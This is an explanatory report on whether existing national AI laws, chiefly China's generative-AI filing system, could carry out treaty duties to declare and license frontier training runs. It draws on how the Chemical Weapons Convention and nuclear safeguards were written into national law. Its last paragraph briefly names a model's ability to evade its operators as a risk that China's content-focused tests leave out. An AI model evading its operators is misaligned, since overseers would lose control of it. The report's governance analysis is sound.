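# Could existing national frontier AI laws carry out treaty duties to declare and license AI development?

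## What a treaty licensing duty would require of national law

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Building one takes a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would require states to track such runs or the chips used for them, report on them abroad, and forbid or license them at home. No such treaty is in force. China, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois do have laws that require developers to file or publish information about their models, or to notify regulators about them. A government that joined a treaty would look first to its existing laws, and whether they were enough would depend on what the treaty required.

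### Why a treaty needs a national law behind it

A treaty is an agreement between states and ordinarily creates duties only for them. If a treaty bans training runs above a certain size and a member state lets a company carry one out, the state is in breach, but the company has broken no rule unless national law also forbids the run. A national law that makes a treaty's duties binding on persons and companies is called implementing legislation. It usually also designates a national authority, the office that collects declarations, issues licenses and deals with the treaty body. Some constitutions give a ratified treaty direct force as domestic law, but a clause addressed to "each Party" still sets no penalty for a judge to impose and no procedure for officials to follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,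 2025) cites as a precedent the 1998 US statute that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, sets the general rules on keeping treaties. Article 26, in Trans-Lex's text of the convention, obliges states to perform every treaty in force "in good faith". Under Article 27, a state "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform. A state that fails to carry out a licensing duty is therefore in breach even if its parliament voted the licensing bill down, its constitution leaves the matter to the provinces, or its regulator has no right to enter a data center. Article 27 allows one narrow exception, set out in Article 46, for a state that joined a treaty in manifest violation of its own fundamental rules on who may conclude treaties.

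LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a treaty database, describes the Convention as codifying customary international law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they have signed a particular text. On that description, the rules in the Convention would also bind the United States, which signed it but never ratified it.

Neither article prescribes the form of the national measure. A state could pass a new act, amend an old one or rely on an existing law, so long as the result satisfies the treaty. It may have little time to draft and pass a statute. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require each state's first register of AI chips within 120 days of entry into force.

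### Declaration, notification, filing, registration, license

These words sound much alike in ordinary speech, but they name duties of very different weight.

A declaration is information that a state gives to a treaty body or other parties about activities on its territory. For example, a health ministry makes one when it reports a disease outbreak to the World Health Organization. A notification goes from a developer to its own government and doesn't require the government's approval. It is like telling the tax office your new address after you move.

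Filing, in the context of AI, is China's procedure by which a company submits a public AI service to the internet regulator, which lists it before launch. Registration puts a developer's identity on an official list as a condition of operating, without any judgment on the safety of its models. A license, also called prior authorization, is permission that a person must obtain before an activity begins. The authority may refuse it, withdraw it or attach conditions, as when a driving license requires the holder to wear glasses.

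Many AI laws now in force are disclosure laws, which require developers to publish or report information but leave them free to proceed with development.

A state can produce the declarations a treaty requires by having developers notify a ministry, which then informs the treaty body. Notifications are not enough for licensing, however detailed they are, because an official who objects to what a developer reports must also have the power to refuse permission before the training run starts.

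### Training compute as the trigger

A licensing law needs a test for which models it covers. The usual test is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Laws write it as a power of ten, such as 10^24 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most rely on a compute threshold.

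Their review gives two main reasons for focusing regulation on compute. First, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Second, compute comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so an authority can find and count them.

Another reason is that an authority has to decide on a license before training begins, when compute is one of the few things anyone can know about a model. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to set limits by what a system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

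Compute is easy to estimate in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and roughly twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak rate. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. An official who knows the size of a cluster can therefore estimate roughly what its owner could train on it, and how soon.

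Legislators would have to deal with the weaknesses of compute as a measure. As Scholefield and colleagues note, scaling laws are observed patterns that may not hold, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or also the later refinement and use of the model. They use different units as well. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) counts 32-bit operations, whereas Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents or the operations actually performed, whichever total is higher. If a national statute counted differently from the treaty, a training run could fall under the treaty but not the statute.

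The thresholds would also change over time. Under Miotti's Article III, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the head of the international technical body could change a threshold immediately, for thirty days, if delay posed a security risk. A legislature that fixed the number in its act would have to amend the act after each change, so in practice the law would need to let the national authority adjust the number by regulation. National laws already in force also use thresholds, set at different levels.

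### What three draft treaties would have states enact

Researchers proposed all three drafts, and none is in force. Miotti offers the 2023 text as a template for governments, and Scher and colleagues call theirs an illustrative example.

Miotti's draft would require each state to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military, above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. Between that threshold and the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, each state would have to require anyone developing or using a system to show that they follow appropriate safeguards. The examples in Article II include information security, risk assessment, predictions of dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. The article does not specify whether developers must show this before training starts, so a state could arguably choose between licensing and continuing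 supervision.

Other articles would require powers that few ministries have by default. Article IV requires each state to be able to detect a dangerous training run and stop it before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, and to rehearse doing so regularly. Article V requires states to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware to international authorities. Article XI leaves each state to regulate developers within its jurisdiction whose activities could threaten national or global security.

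The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 gives no figure for the threshold. AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise it. For models above the threshold, an institute or another public body would run evaluations during development, at intervals the institutes approve, with access to some or all of a model's inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Developers often cooperated with such institutes voluntarily at the time, but a party to this treaty would need a statute that gives an institute the power to make a company stop. It would also need rules for accrediting the private auditors who could check a developer's security and management.

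The same proposal would also require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify who their customers are and report how much compute each one uses. The review also describes a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which a firm would need a license to train above a threshold and cloud companies could turn away firms without one. That would give a licensing authority a second point of control, if national law also put the duty on cloud companies.

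The most detailed requirements are in an agreement proposed in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Article IV would require each state to ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP; the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that amount. A state would thus have to outlaw new training at the frontier and require licenses for smaller runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

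Before a run in that band begins, the state must give the agreement's international technical body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and approve the run in writing. (The article explicitly requires approval, although a line in the commentary describes reporting without it.) If monitoring later finds worrying capabilities, the technical body can order a pause. A parallel version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under that version, a run counts as approved if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time. Under either version, national law would have to forbid the developer to start while the decision was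 pending.

Article V of the MIRI agreement covers every chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would submit a register of these clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Planned transfers of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A law that applied only to AI developers could not produce this register, because developers often rent their chips. The state would have to require whoever owns or operates the hardware to report it.

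Inspection would require further legislation. Article VII provides for continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters are used, and under Article X a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, up to 20 times a year. Most data centers are private property, so a statute would have to authorise foreign inspectors to enter them. Article IX requires each state to create or empower a domestic agency and to enact or amend statutes so that it can impose deterrent penalties. This requirement covers only banned research, chiefly work on better AI algorithms and chips. The agreement also requires a ban on unlawful training runs but leaves the sanction to each state.

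People were still arguing for duties of this kind in late 2026. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), published a day later, added that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. This only works if someone in each state has a legal duty to report and to let the auditor in.

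### Eight questions for any national law

The provisions of the three drafts yield eight questions by which to judge whether an existing law could carry a treaty duty.

1. Coverage: does the law reach every training run above the treaty's threshold, and the owners of large chip clusters as well as developers? The thresholds come from Article II of Miotti's draft and Article IV of Scher and colleagues, the clusters from the latter's Article V.

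2. Timing: does the duty fall due before training begins, or only around the release of the finished model? Article IV of Scher and colleagues requires the report before the run starts.

3. Information required: must the developer supply the planned compute, the code and access to the data, and must the chip owner supply an inventory? Articles IV and V of Scher and colleagues list these items.

4. Power to refuse: can an authority withhold permission, and must the developer wait for an answer? This follows from the written approval in Article IV of Scher and colleagues.

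5. Power to inspect and stop: can officials enter the site, examine the model and halt a run already under way? Miotti's Article IV requires the capacity to halt, Scholefield and colleagues require audits and pauses, and Articles VII and X of Scher and colleagues add international inspection.

6. Internal and government use: does the law cover a model that a company uses only in-house, before or without releasing it to the public, and models that the state or its armed forces build? Miotti's Article II applies to civilian and military development alike, and Scholefield and colleagues would include the public sector.

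7. Sharing with a treaty body: may the national authority pass what it learns to an international organisation, trade secrets included? States would have to report hardware under Miotti's Article V, and both training runs and chips under Articles IV and V of Scher and colleagues.

8. Penalties: does a developer who ignores the duty face a sanction heavy enough to deter a company of its size? Miotti's Article V calls for appropriate enforcement measures in general terms, and Article IX of Scher and colleagues demands proportionate and deterrent penalties for banned research, a standard that a state could extend to unlicensed training.

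## How earlier arms control treaties were written into national law, 1968 to 2004

No state has yet had to answer these eight questions for an AI treaty, but many have faced similar ones about uranium and toxic chemicals. The Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited government-owned missiles and warheads, so they required little of private firms. Treaties on nuclear material and chemicals covered civilian industry, and each government had to find out whether its existing laws could carry out the new duties.

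### Nuclear material: a licensing system already in place

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify all their nuclear material. Under the agency's standard agreement, published in 1972, each state keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium that every site holds, receives and ships. IAEA inspectors then check the accounts against the material.

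For states with a nuclear industry, this was mostly an extension of existing law. They generally already required a license to hold nuclear material, for safety and security reasons, and regulators could add bookkeeping and access for inspectors to the license conditions. Licensing suited the treaty because both applied to nuclear material.

National governments also kept the power to punish companies. The IAEA can inspect a country and report it to the UN Security Council, but it has no authority to act itself (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

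### What the Chemical Weapons Convention asks of a legislature

The chemical industry had no comparable system. States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. The treaty bans chemical weapons. It also requires monitoring of civilian factories, because many ingredients of poison gas have ordinary uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, collects member states' declarations and sends inspectors.

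Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each state to ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory are used only for permitted purposes, and to declare the relevant sites. Article VII obliges it to pass the necessary laws, especially criminal laws, and to tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) what it has done, according to *National Implementation Measures* by VERTIC, a London nonprofit that helps governments draft such laws. The criminal laws must also cover the state's own nationals when they act abroad. Article VII also requires each state to have a national authority that deals with the OPCW. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that a joint meeting of ministries directs the work at the national level, with a parallel mechanism at the local level.

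How much a state must declare depends on the chemical. The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how directly they can be used as weapons or made into them, and how widely industry uses them. A fourth group covers most other organic chemicals that factories make in bulk. The Convention's Verification Annex sets the yearly quantities above which declaration is required.

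| Group | Example | State declares a site above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, for medical or research use | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne (1 or 100 kilograms for three very toxic chemicals) | 10 tonnes (10 kilograms or 1 tonne) |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other discrete organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes (30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes |

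Only Schedule 1 involves anything like a license. The state must approve any facility that makes these chemicals in more than laboratory amounts, and the Convention caps how much it may make. For the other groups of chemicals, the state must know what factories do but need not approve them. As of December 2003, states had declared 5,460 commercial sites, of which 27 handled Schedule 1 chemicals, according to *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

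### One plant, from the ledger to The Hague

A hypothetical American plant makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, which makers of inks and dyes buy as a solvent. The chemical is on Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention because it can also be used to make mustard gas.

The plant's managers first have to realise that the Convention covers their product, which is harder than it sounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the American system, rules on cases where companies are unsure whether they have to report. It made 338 such rulings from 2000 to early 2006, according to its five-year review, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

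Next they compare their output with the threshold. A site must report if it made, processed or consumed more than 1 tonne in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to in the next one. The plant's 12 tonnes is well over that, and it would still have to report if it had stopped production the year before.

Each year, the state must send the OPCW a forecast of the coming year's activity and a report on the previous year's. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the forecast for Schedule 2 chemicals is due at least 60 days before the year begins, and the report on past activity is due within 90 days after it ends. For output in 2027, the deadlines are early November 2026 and the end of March 2028. These deadlines bind the state, so national law has to set earlier ones for companies. The British declarations use data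 from universities and government bodies as well as firms.

In the United States, companies send their figures to the Commerce Department, which passes them through the State Department to the OPCW as the country's declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that head-office staff sometimes filled in the forms from sales records, although the treaty requires figures for production, processing and consumption. Their companies then had to correct the declarations.

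Because the plant makes more than 10 tonnes, inspectors may visit. A host team of six to eight officials, plus someone from the FBI, accompanies them, decides which areas they may enter and can have unrelated equipment covered. The inspectors check the declaration against the plant's records. They may also take samples, though by 2006 they had taken them at only two industrial inspections worldwide. Companies put the average cost of an inspection at about $24,000, 55% less than the Bureau had predicted in 1999.

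The plant never needs permission to make thiodiglycol. A state could carry out all these steps with a reporting law and a right of entry.

### The American delay, 1997 to 2000

The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the Convention's drafters built in at least two years between the first signatures and entry into force, partly so that states could pass their laws. The actual gap was more than four years, but the United States still joined without an implementing act. The Senate approved ratification on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

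According to GAO, the United States' first industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention were due 30 days after it joined, which matches Article VI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* gives the deadline as July 1997. The United States missed both dates by more than two and a half years.

Congress caused the first half of the delay. Both houses passed an implementing bill in 1997, but the House added a rider just before the recess and the Senate never voted on the amended version, so the bill did not become law. The chemical industry had supported ratification and accepted the reporting duties. It now had no rules on how to report, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998 as part of a large spending bill.

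The delay continued after the act passed because federal agencies argued over who would do what. President Clinton divided the work among them by executive order in June 1999, and the Commerce Department issued its regulations on 30 December. The first industry declarations went to the OPCW in March 2000, 17 months after the statute, which had itself come 18 months after ratification. The first industrial inspection took place in May.

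Over the same period, the United States did declare its chemical weapons sites and open them to inspectors, as Smithson's *Still Rudderless* recorded in 1999. The government controlled those sites, but its legal authority to require declarations and inspections from private factories came with the 1998 act, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The American delay also affected other countries. The Arms Control Association reported that the OPCW had to move some of the industrial inspections it had scheduled in the United States for 1999 to other countries, which resented the extra visits to their factories. Smithson wrote that several countries, including Italy, China, France and Germany, threatened to stop inspections on their territory until the United States declared its industry. She also warned that the missing American declarations gave other governments an excuse to file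 incomplete ones. Several had apparently filed late, partial or inaccurate declarations, though it is hard to say how many would have done so anyway.

The new law also fell short of the treaty in places. Members of the Convention can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to any suspected site, and the inspected state may not refuse it. Yet section 6727 of title 22 of the U.S. Code lets the President refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Another provision bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reported concern that other nations would use these clauses as an excuse to adopt similar ones. Neither clause would excuse a breach under the Vienna Convention's rule on internal law. No state had requested a challenge inspection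 by the end of 2003, so the President's power to refuse one was still untested.

### How many states have complete laws

Many states took even longer than the United States to write the Chemical Weapons Convention into national law. In February 2006, nearly nine years after the treaty took effect, 86% of members had a national authority but only 35% had adopted all the necessary laws and administrative measures, according to OPCW figures published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. OPCW officials told GAO that many governments lacked the legal expertise and money to draft the laws.

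OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 166 of 193 members had reported some implementing legislation by 31 July 2025. Of those, 130 had laws covering everything on the OPCW's minimum list, which includes definitions, bans, penalties, reporting on trade in the scheduled chemicals and a legal basis for regulations. The other 36 covered part of the list. The remaining 27 members had reported no legislation, and only nine of them had answered that year's request for information. Every member except Somalia had a national authority. A government can designate an authority by decree, but a statute has to pass through parliament, and some drafts had been before parliament for years.

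Fewer states reported having powers like those an AI treaty would need. The OPCW counted 114 states with full licensing rules for Schedule 1 production, 118 with full powers of access for inspectors and 127 with protection for confidential information. States without relevant factories don't strictly need licensing rules, so these counts understate compliance somewhat. But the counts rely on states' own reports, and some states told the OPCW that they lacked a full picture of their own laws.

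In November 2019 members agreed changes to Schedule 1 that took effect in June 2020. Five years later, according to the same report, 82 states had brought their law into line or had needed no amendment, 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had made no change or had not told the OPCW of one. Some national laws copy the schedules into the act, some put them in regulations, and others refer to the treaty's own list. Referring to the treaty's list is the quickest method where a constitution allows it, and a statute could refer to an AI treaty's compute thresholds in the same way.

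Members now file their declarations more punctually. As of October 2003, nearly a third had not filed their annual declarations on time, which made it hard to plan inspections and track shipments. For 2026, OPCW (2026) recorded that three states missed the deadline for forecasts of Schedule 1 activity and that 24 had filed by the end of March.

### The Additional Protocol and Resolution 1540

By the 1990s nuclear law also had a gap, because accounts and licenses covered only declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared sites. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement with the agency. It requires the state to report activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as researching the fuel cycle, making centrifuge parts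 and exporting specialised equipment. It also gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

A workshop that made centrifuge rotors but held no uranium would often need no nuclear license, so a regulator could not impose duties on it through license conditions. Britain passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 to obtain extra information and access. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw the firms it already licensed, and the Commerce Department oversaw other private firms.

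The United States also put national rules in place before its nuclear safeguards protocol took effect. It signed the protocol in 1998, passed an implementing act in December 2006, issued regulations in late 2008 and brought the protocol into force in January 2009. This avoided a repeat of its experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bound the country before it could comply, but the process took more than ten years.

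In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, a faster route than a treaty because it binds every UN member without ratification. Each state must have "appropriate effective laws" that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must keep controls on related materials, borders and exports. States were to report to a Security Council committee within six months. By the committee's 2022 review, more than 180 of the 193 members had filed at least one report. The Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032.

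Those figures count reports, and a state can file one saying it has no law. The OPCW's numbers give a rough check on the chemical part, since the Convention and the resolution reinforce each other on national legislation, chemical security and customs (OPCW, 2026). If 27 members of the Convention had still reported no implementing law in 2025, a binding order from the Security Council had not closed the gap in 21 years.

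### Which old laws could carry the new duties

Existing customs and export controls were the easiest to adapt to treaty duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) records that the US State and Commerce Departments applied the Convention's export limits under powers they already had. Customs officers were already at the ports, and a ministry could add a chemical to their lists of controlled goods.

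Older export laws could also hinder inspections. American arms export rules covered technical data on some scheduled chemicals and made no exception for OPCW inspectors, so the State Department had to authorise any release of this data to them. If an AI treaty required a state to show training code to foreign inspectors, the state's export laws could require similar authorisation.

Industrial licensing worked where the license covered the activity in the treaty, as it did for nuclear material. Safety reporting was only partly useful. The European Union's 1996 directive on major accidents, Seveso II, required operators to notify authorities of sites that held dangerous substances above set amounts. A ministry could use those notices to find chemical plants. But the notices covered the amount on a site at one time, while declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover the amount a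 site makes, processes or consumes in a year, so a ministry could not simply reuse the safety figures in its declaration.

Four duties nearly always required a new law or new provisions in an old one. States had to prohibit private persons, under penalty, from doing what the treaty forbade governments to do; make firms report in the treaty's own units; let foreign inspectors onto private property; and protect trade secrets that went abroad. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court narrowly interpreted the American law that bans private persons from using chemical weapons. In a 1993 paper, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, called the conflict between verification and trade secrets unavoidable but thought companies could reduce the risk by preparing.

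### Where AI differs

An AI treaty would be easier to carry out in some ways than the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that regulators could focus on the five to ten largest companies, and that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Chemical inspectors had to consider thousands of factories. The advantage of having few companies to regulate shrinks if a treaty also covers the owners of small clusters, as it would under the proposal to register anything above 16 H100s.

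Belfield explicitly bases his case on the assumption that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. He accepts that the scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training changed this. Sarin's formula, by contrast, does not change. A model's owner can also copy it, which nobody can do with a tonne of phosgene.

Timing is a more practical problem. Forecasts and reports once or twice a year suit a factory that makes much the same thing every month, but a training run can start and finish between two reports. If a legislature copied the chemical timetable, the authority would learn about some runs only after they ended. The licensing model is also an imperfect match. A state approves a Schedule 1 facility, which can then work within its limits, while Scher and colleagues would require approval of each training run in their middle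 band.

The comparison with an AI treaty may be weakest on politics. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned weapons that few chemical companies wanted to sell, and the American industry supported it, but Congress still took 18 months to pass the implementing law. An AI treaty would restrict the main product of the companies it regulated, so its implementing law would probably take longer to pass.

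## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI, 2021 to 2026

In March 2022, before the EU or any American state had a law on frontier models, China began making companies file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which mainly polices online content. Many lawyers treat the CAC's procedure for generative AI as an approval, which seems close to what a licensing treaty would require, but companies must file only when they offer a finished service to the Chinese public. They can train a model and use it in-house without filing.

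### Three layers of rules

The oldest rules in the system govern recommendation algorithms and were issued by the CAC and three other agencies at the end of 2021. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, lists news feeds, short-video apps, search rankings and online shopping among the uses covered. Providers must file if their service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise the public. Chinese regulators had used this test since 2018 for services such as forums, chat rooms and livestreams, where people speak in public or might organise.

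Filing under these rules requires little from providers. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report online. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, inferred from that deadline that regulators originally intended the filings to be a simple record of products already on the market.

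Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. They cover software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and extend the filing duty to companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for corporate clients.

Seven agencies issued the third layer, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023, and it took effect that August (English text in AGORA, 2023). Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the older rules if its generative AI service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Interim Measures therefore formally created no new procedure.

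### Three procedures that share a name

In practice, officials built a second and much harder filing procedure for generative AI. Lawyers call the combination "dual filing", and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still described it that way two years after Bit Wise's interviews. A third, lighter procedure applies to products built on someone else's model. English-language reports often use "register" for all three, which makes the official counts easy to misread.

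| Procedure | Who goes through it | Where | What officials do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis or generative services that can influence the public | The CAC's national online system | Check the forms, largely as a formality |
| Generative AI service filing | Providers of generative services open to the public | The provincial cyberspace office, then the national CAC | Test the model, sometimes over several rounds |
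| Application registration | Providers whose product calls a model already on file | The local cyberspace office | List the product |

The last procedure registers a product, whereas some American states have introduced registration for developers. It adds little information useful to a treaty body, because the product does not use a new model.

### One chatbot's way through the procedure

To offer the public a chatbot based on a model it trained itself, a company in Beijing files its algorithm online and then applies to the city's cyberspace office for a service filing. According to Bit Wise, the application includes a report on the company's own security assessment, the user agreement, the company's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

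TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, sets out what the assessment must show. It names 31 risks, and the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers them. Testers draw 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

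Next, the company gives officials test accounts so they can question the chatbot before it launches. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who runs these tests. Some said provincial offices run their own, others said those offices only forward the papers to the national CAC, and a few lawyers said the CAC had hired outside testers. If the officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and submits it again. Once they are satisfied, the service appears on an official list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

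Beijing says filing takes two months on average. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) attributes the faster pace to one-on-one guidance for applicants and reports that 216 models have been filed in the city. Other provinces may be slower.

A company can't formally fail the filing process. One lawyer told Bit Wise that unsuccessful applicants adjust their models and try again, though some are stuck repeating this for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many services it has delayed or for how long.

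### Filing in the text, approval in practice

Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this process licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms now merely register their security assessments and need no license, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators treat the process more like licensing because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The interviews support Sheehan's account, since officials get access before launch and can keep a service offline. But the interviews were with a few lawyers in the spring of 2024, who described a procedure that changed from month to month.

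Companies and journalists also refer to filing as approval. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services running on phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing, as The Beijing News' *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported. Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) used the word for American readers, and China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) attributed it to Apple's Tim Cook. Apple had offered these features in the United States since October 2024, but it is unclear how much of the delay the regulator caused. Like a permit, the filing covered only certain devices. Apple completed a further filing in November to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

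Zhang has the stronger legal argument. Article 23 of the Interim Measures deals separately with "administrative permits", which a provider needs only where another law or regulation requires them. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, the national legislature and the State Council, China's cabinet, can create licenses, and local bodies can within limits, but ministries cannot create them through their own measures. The same law entitles a license applicant to a decision within a set time, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal, whereas a company whose filing stalls has no such refusal to appeal.

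The CAC therefore could not license training runs under a treaty just by extending its current procedure to them. China would need a national law or a State Council regulation. In 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted an AI law that would have required permits for activities on a "negative list". The government has not adopted the draft, which outside experts discuss in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November 2026 that China still had no national AI law, though an official of the state planning agency had just promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one, with safety standards for AI's whole life cycle.

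Filing has also become useful to companies for reasons besides market access. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) offers local organisations up to half the cost of using an AI model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, but only if the CAC has the model's service on file. The subsidy covers models that a customer runs on its own machines, so a developer that sells only to businesses has a reason to file even if the Interim Measures don't require it to.

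### The official counts

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The filing counts for 2023 and 2024 come from a CAC report summarised in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). The counts for 2025 come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figure of 105 registrations at the end of 2024 is the 435 at the end of 2025 minus the 330 added during 2025.

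The Cyberspace Administration of China's July notice, reproduced in TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), said that 988 generative AI services had completed filing by 30 June. Later figures confirm this count. The regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 services, including 133 added in September and October. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 124 added in July and August. Subtracting both additions from the total leaves 988.

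The number of filed services quadrupled in 22 months. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. A treaty authority would have a far smaller caseload, because the 1,245 entries include services of every size. The lists do not record how much compute went into each service.

### Dangerous answers and dangerous abilities

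Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the CAC's main concern, although the agency has not published the questions its testers ask. The 2024 technical document also suggests a focus on content. It sorts its 31 risks into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical advice. None of these groups covers whether a model could break into a computer network, help to design a pathogen or evade its operators, though a question about terrorism might reveal that a chatbot will explain how to make a bomb.

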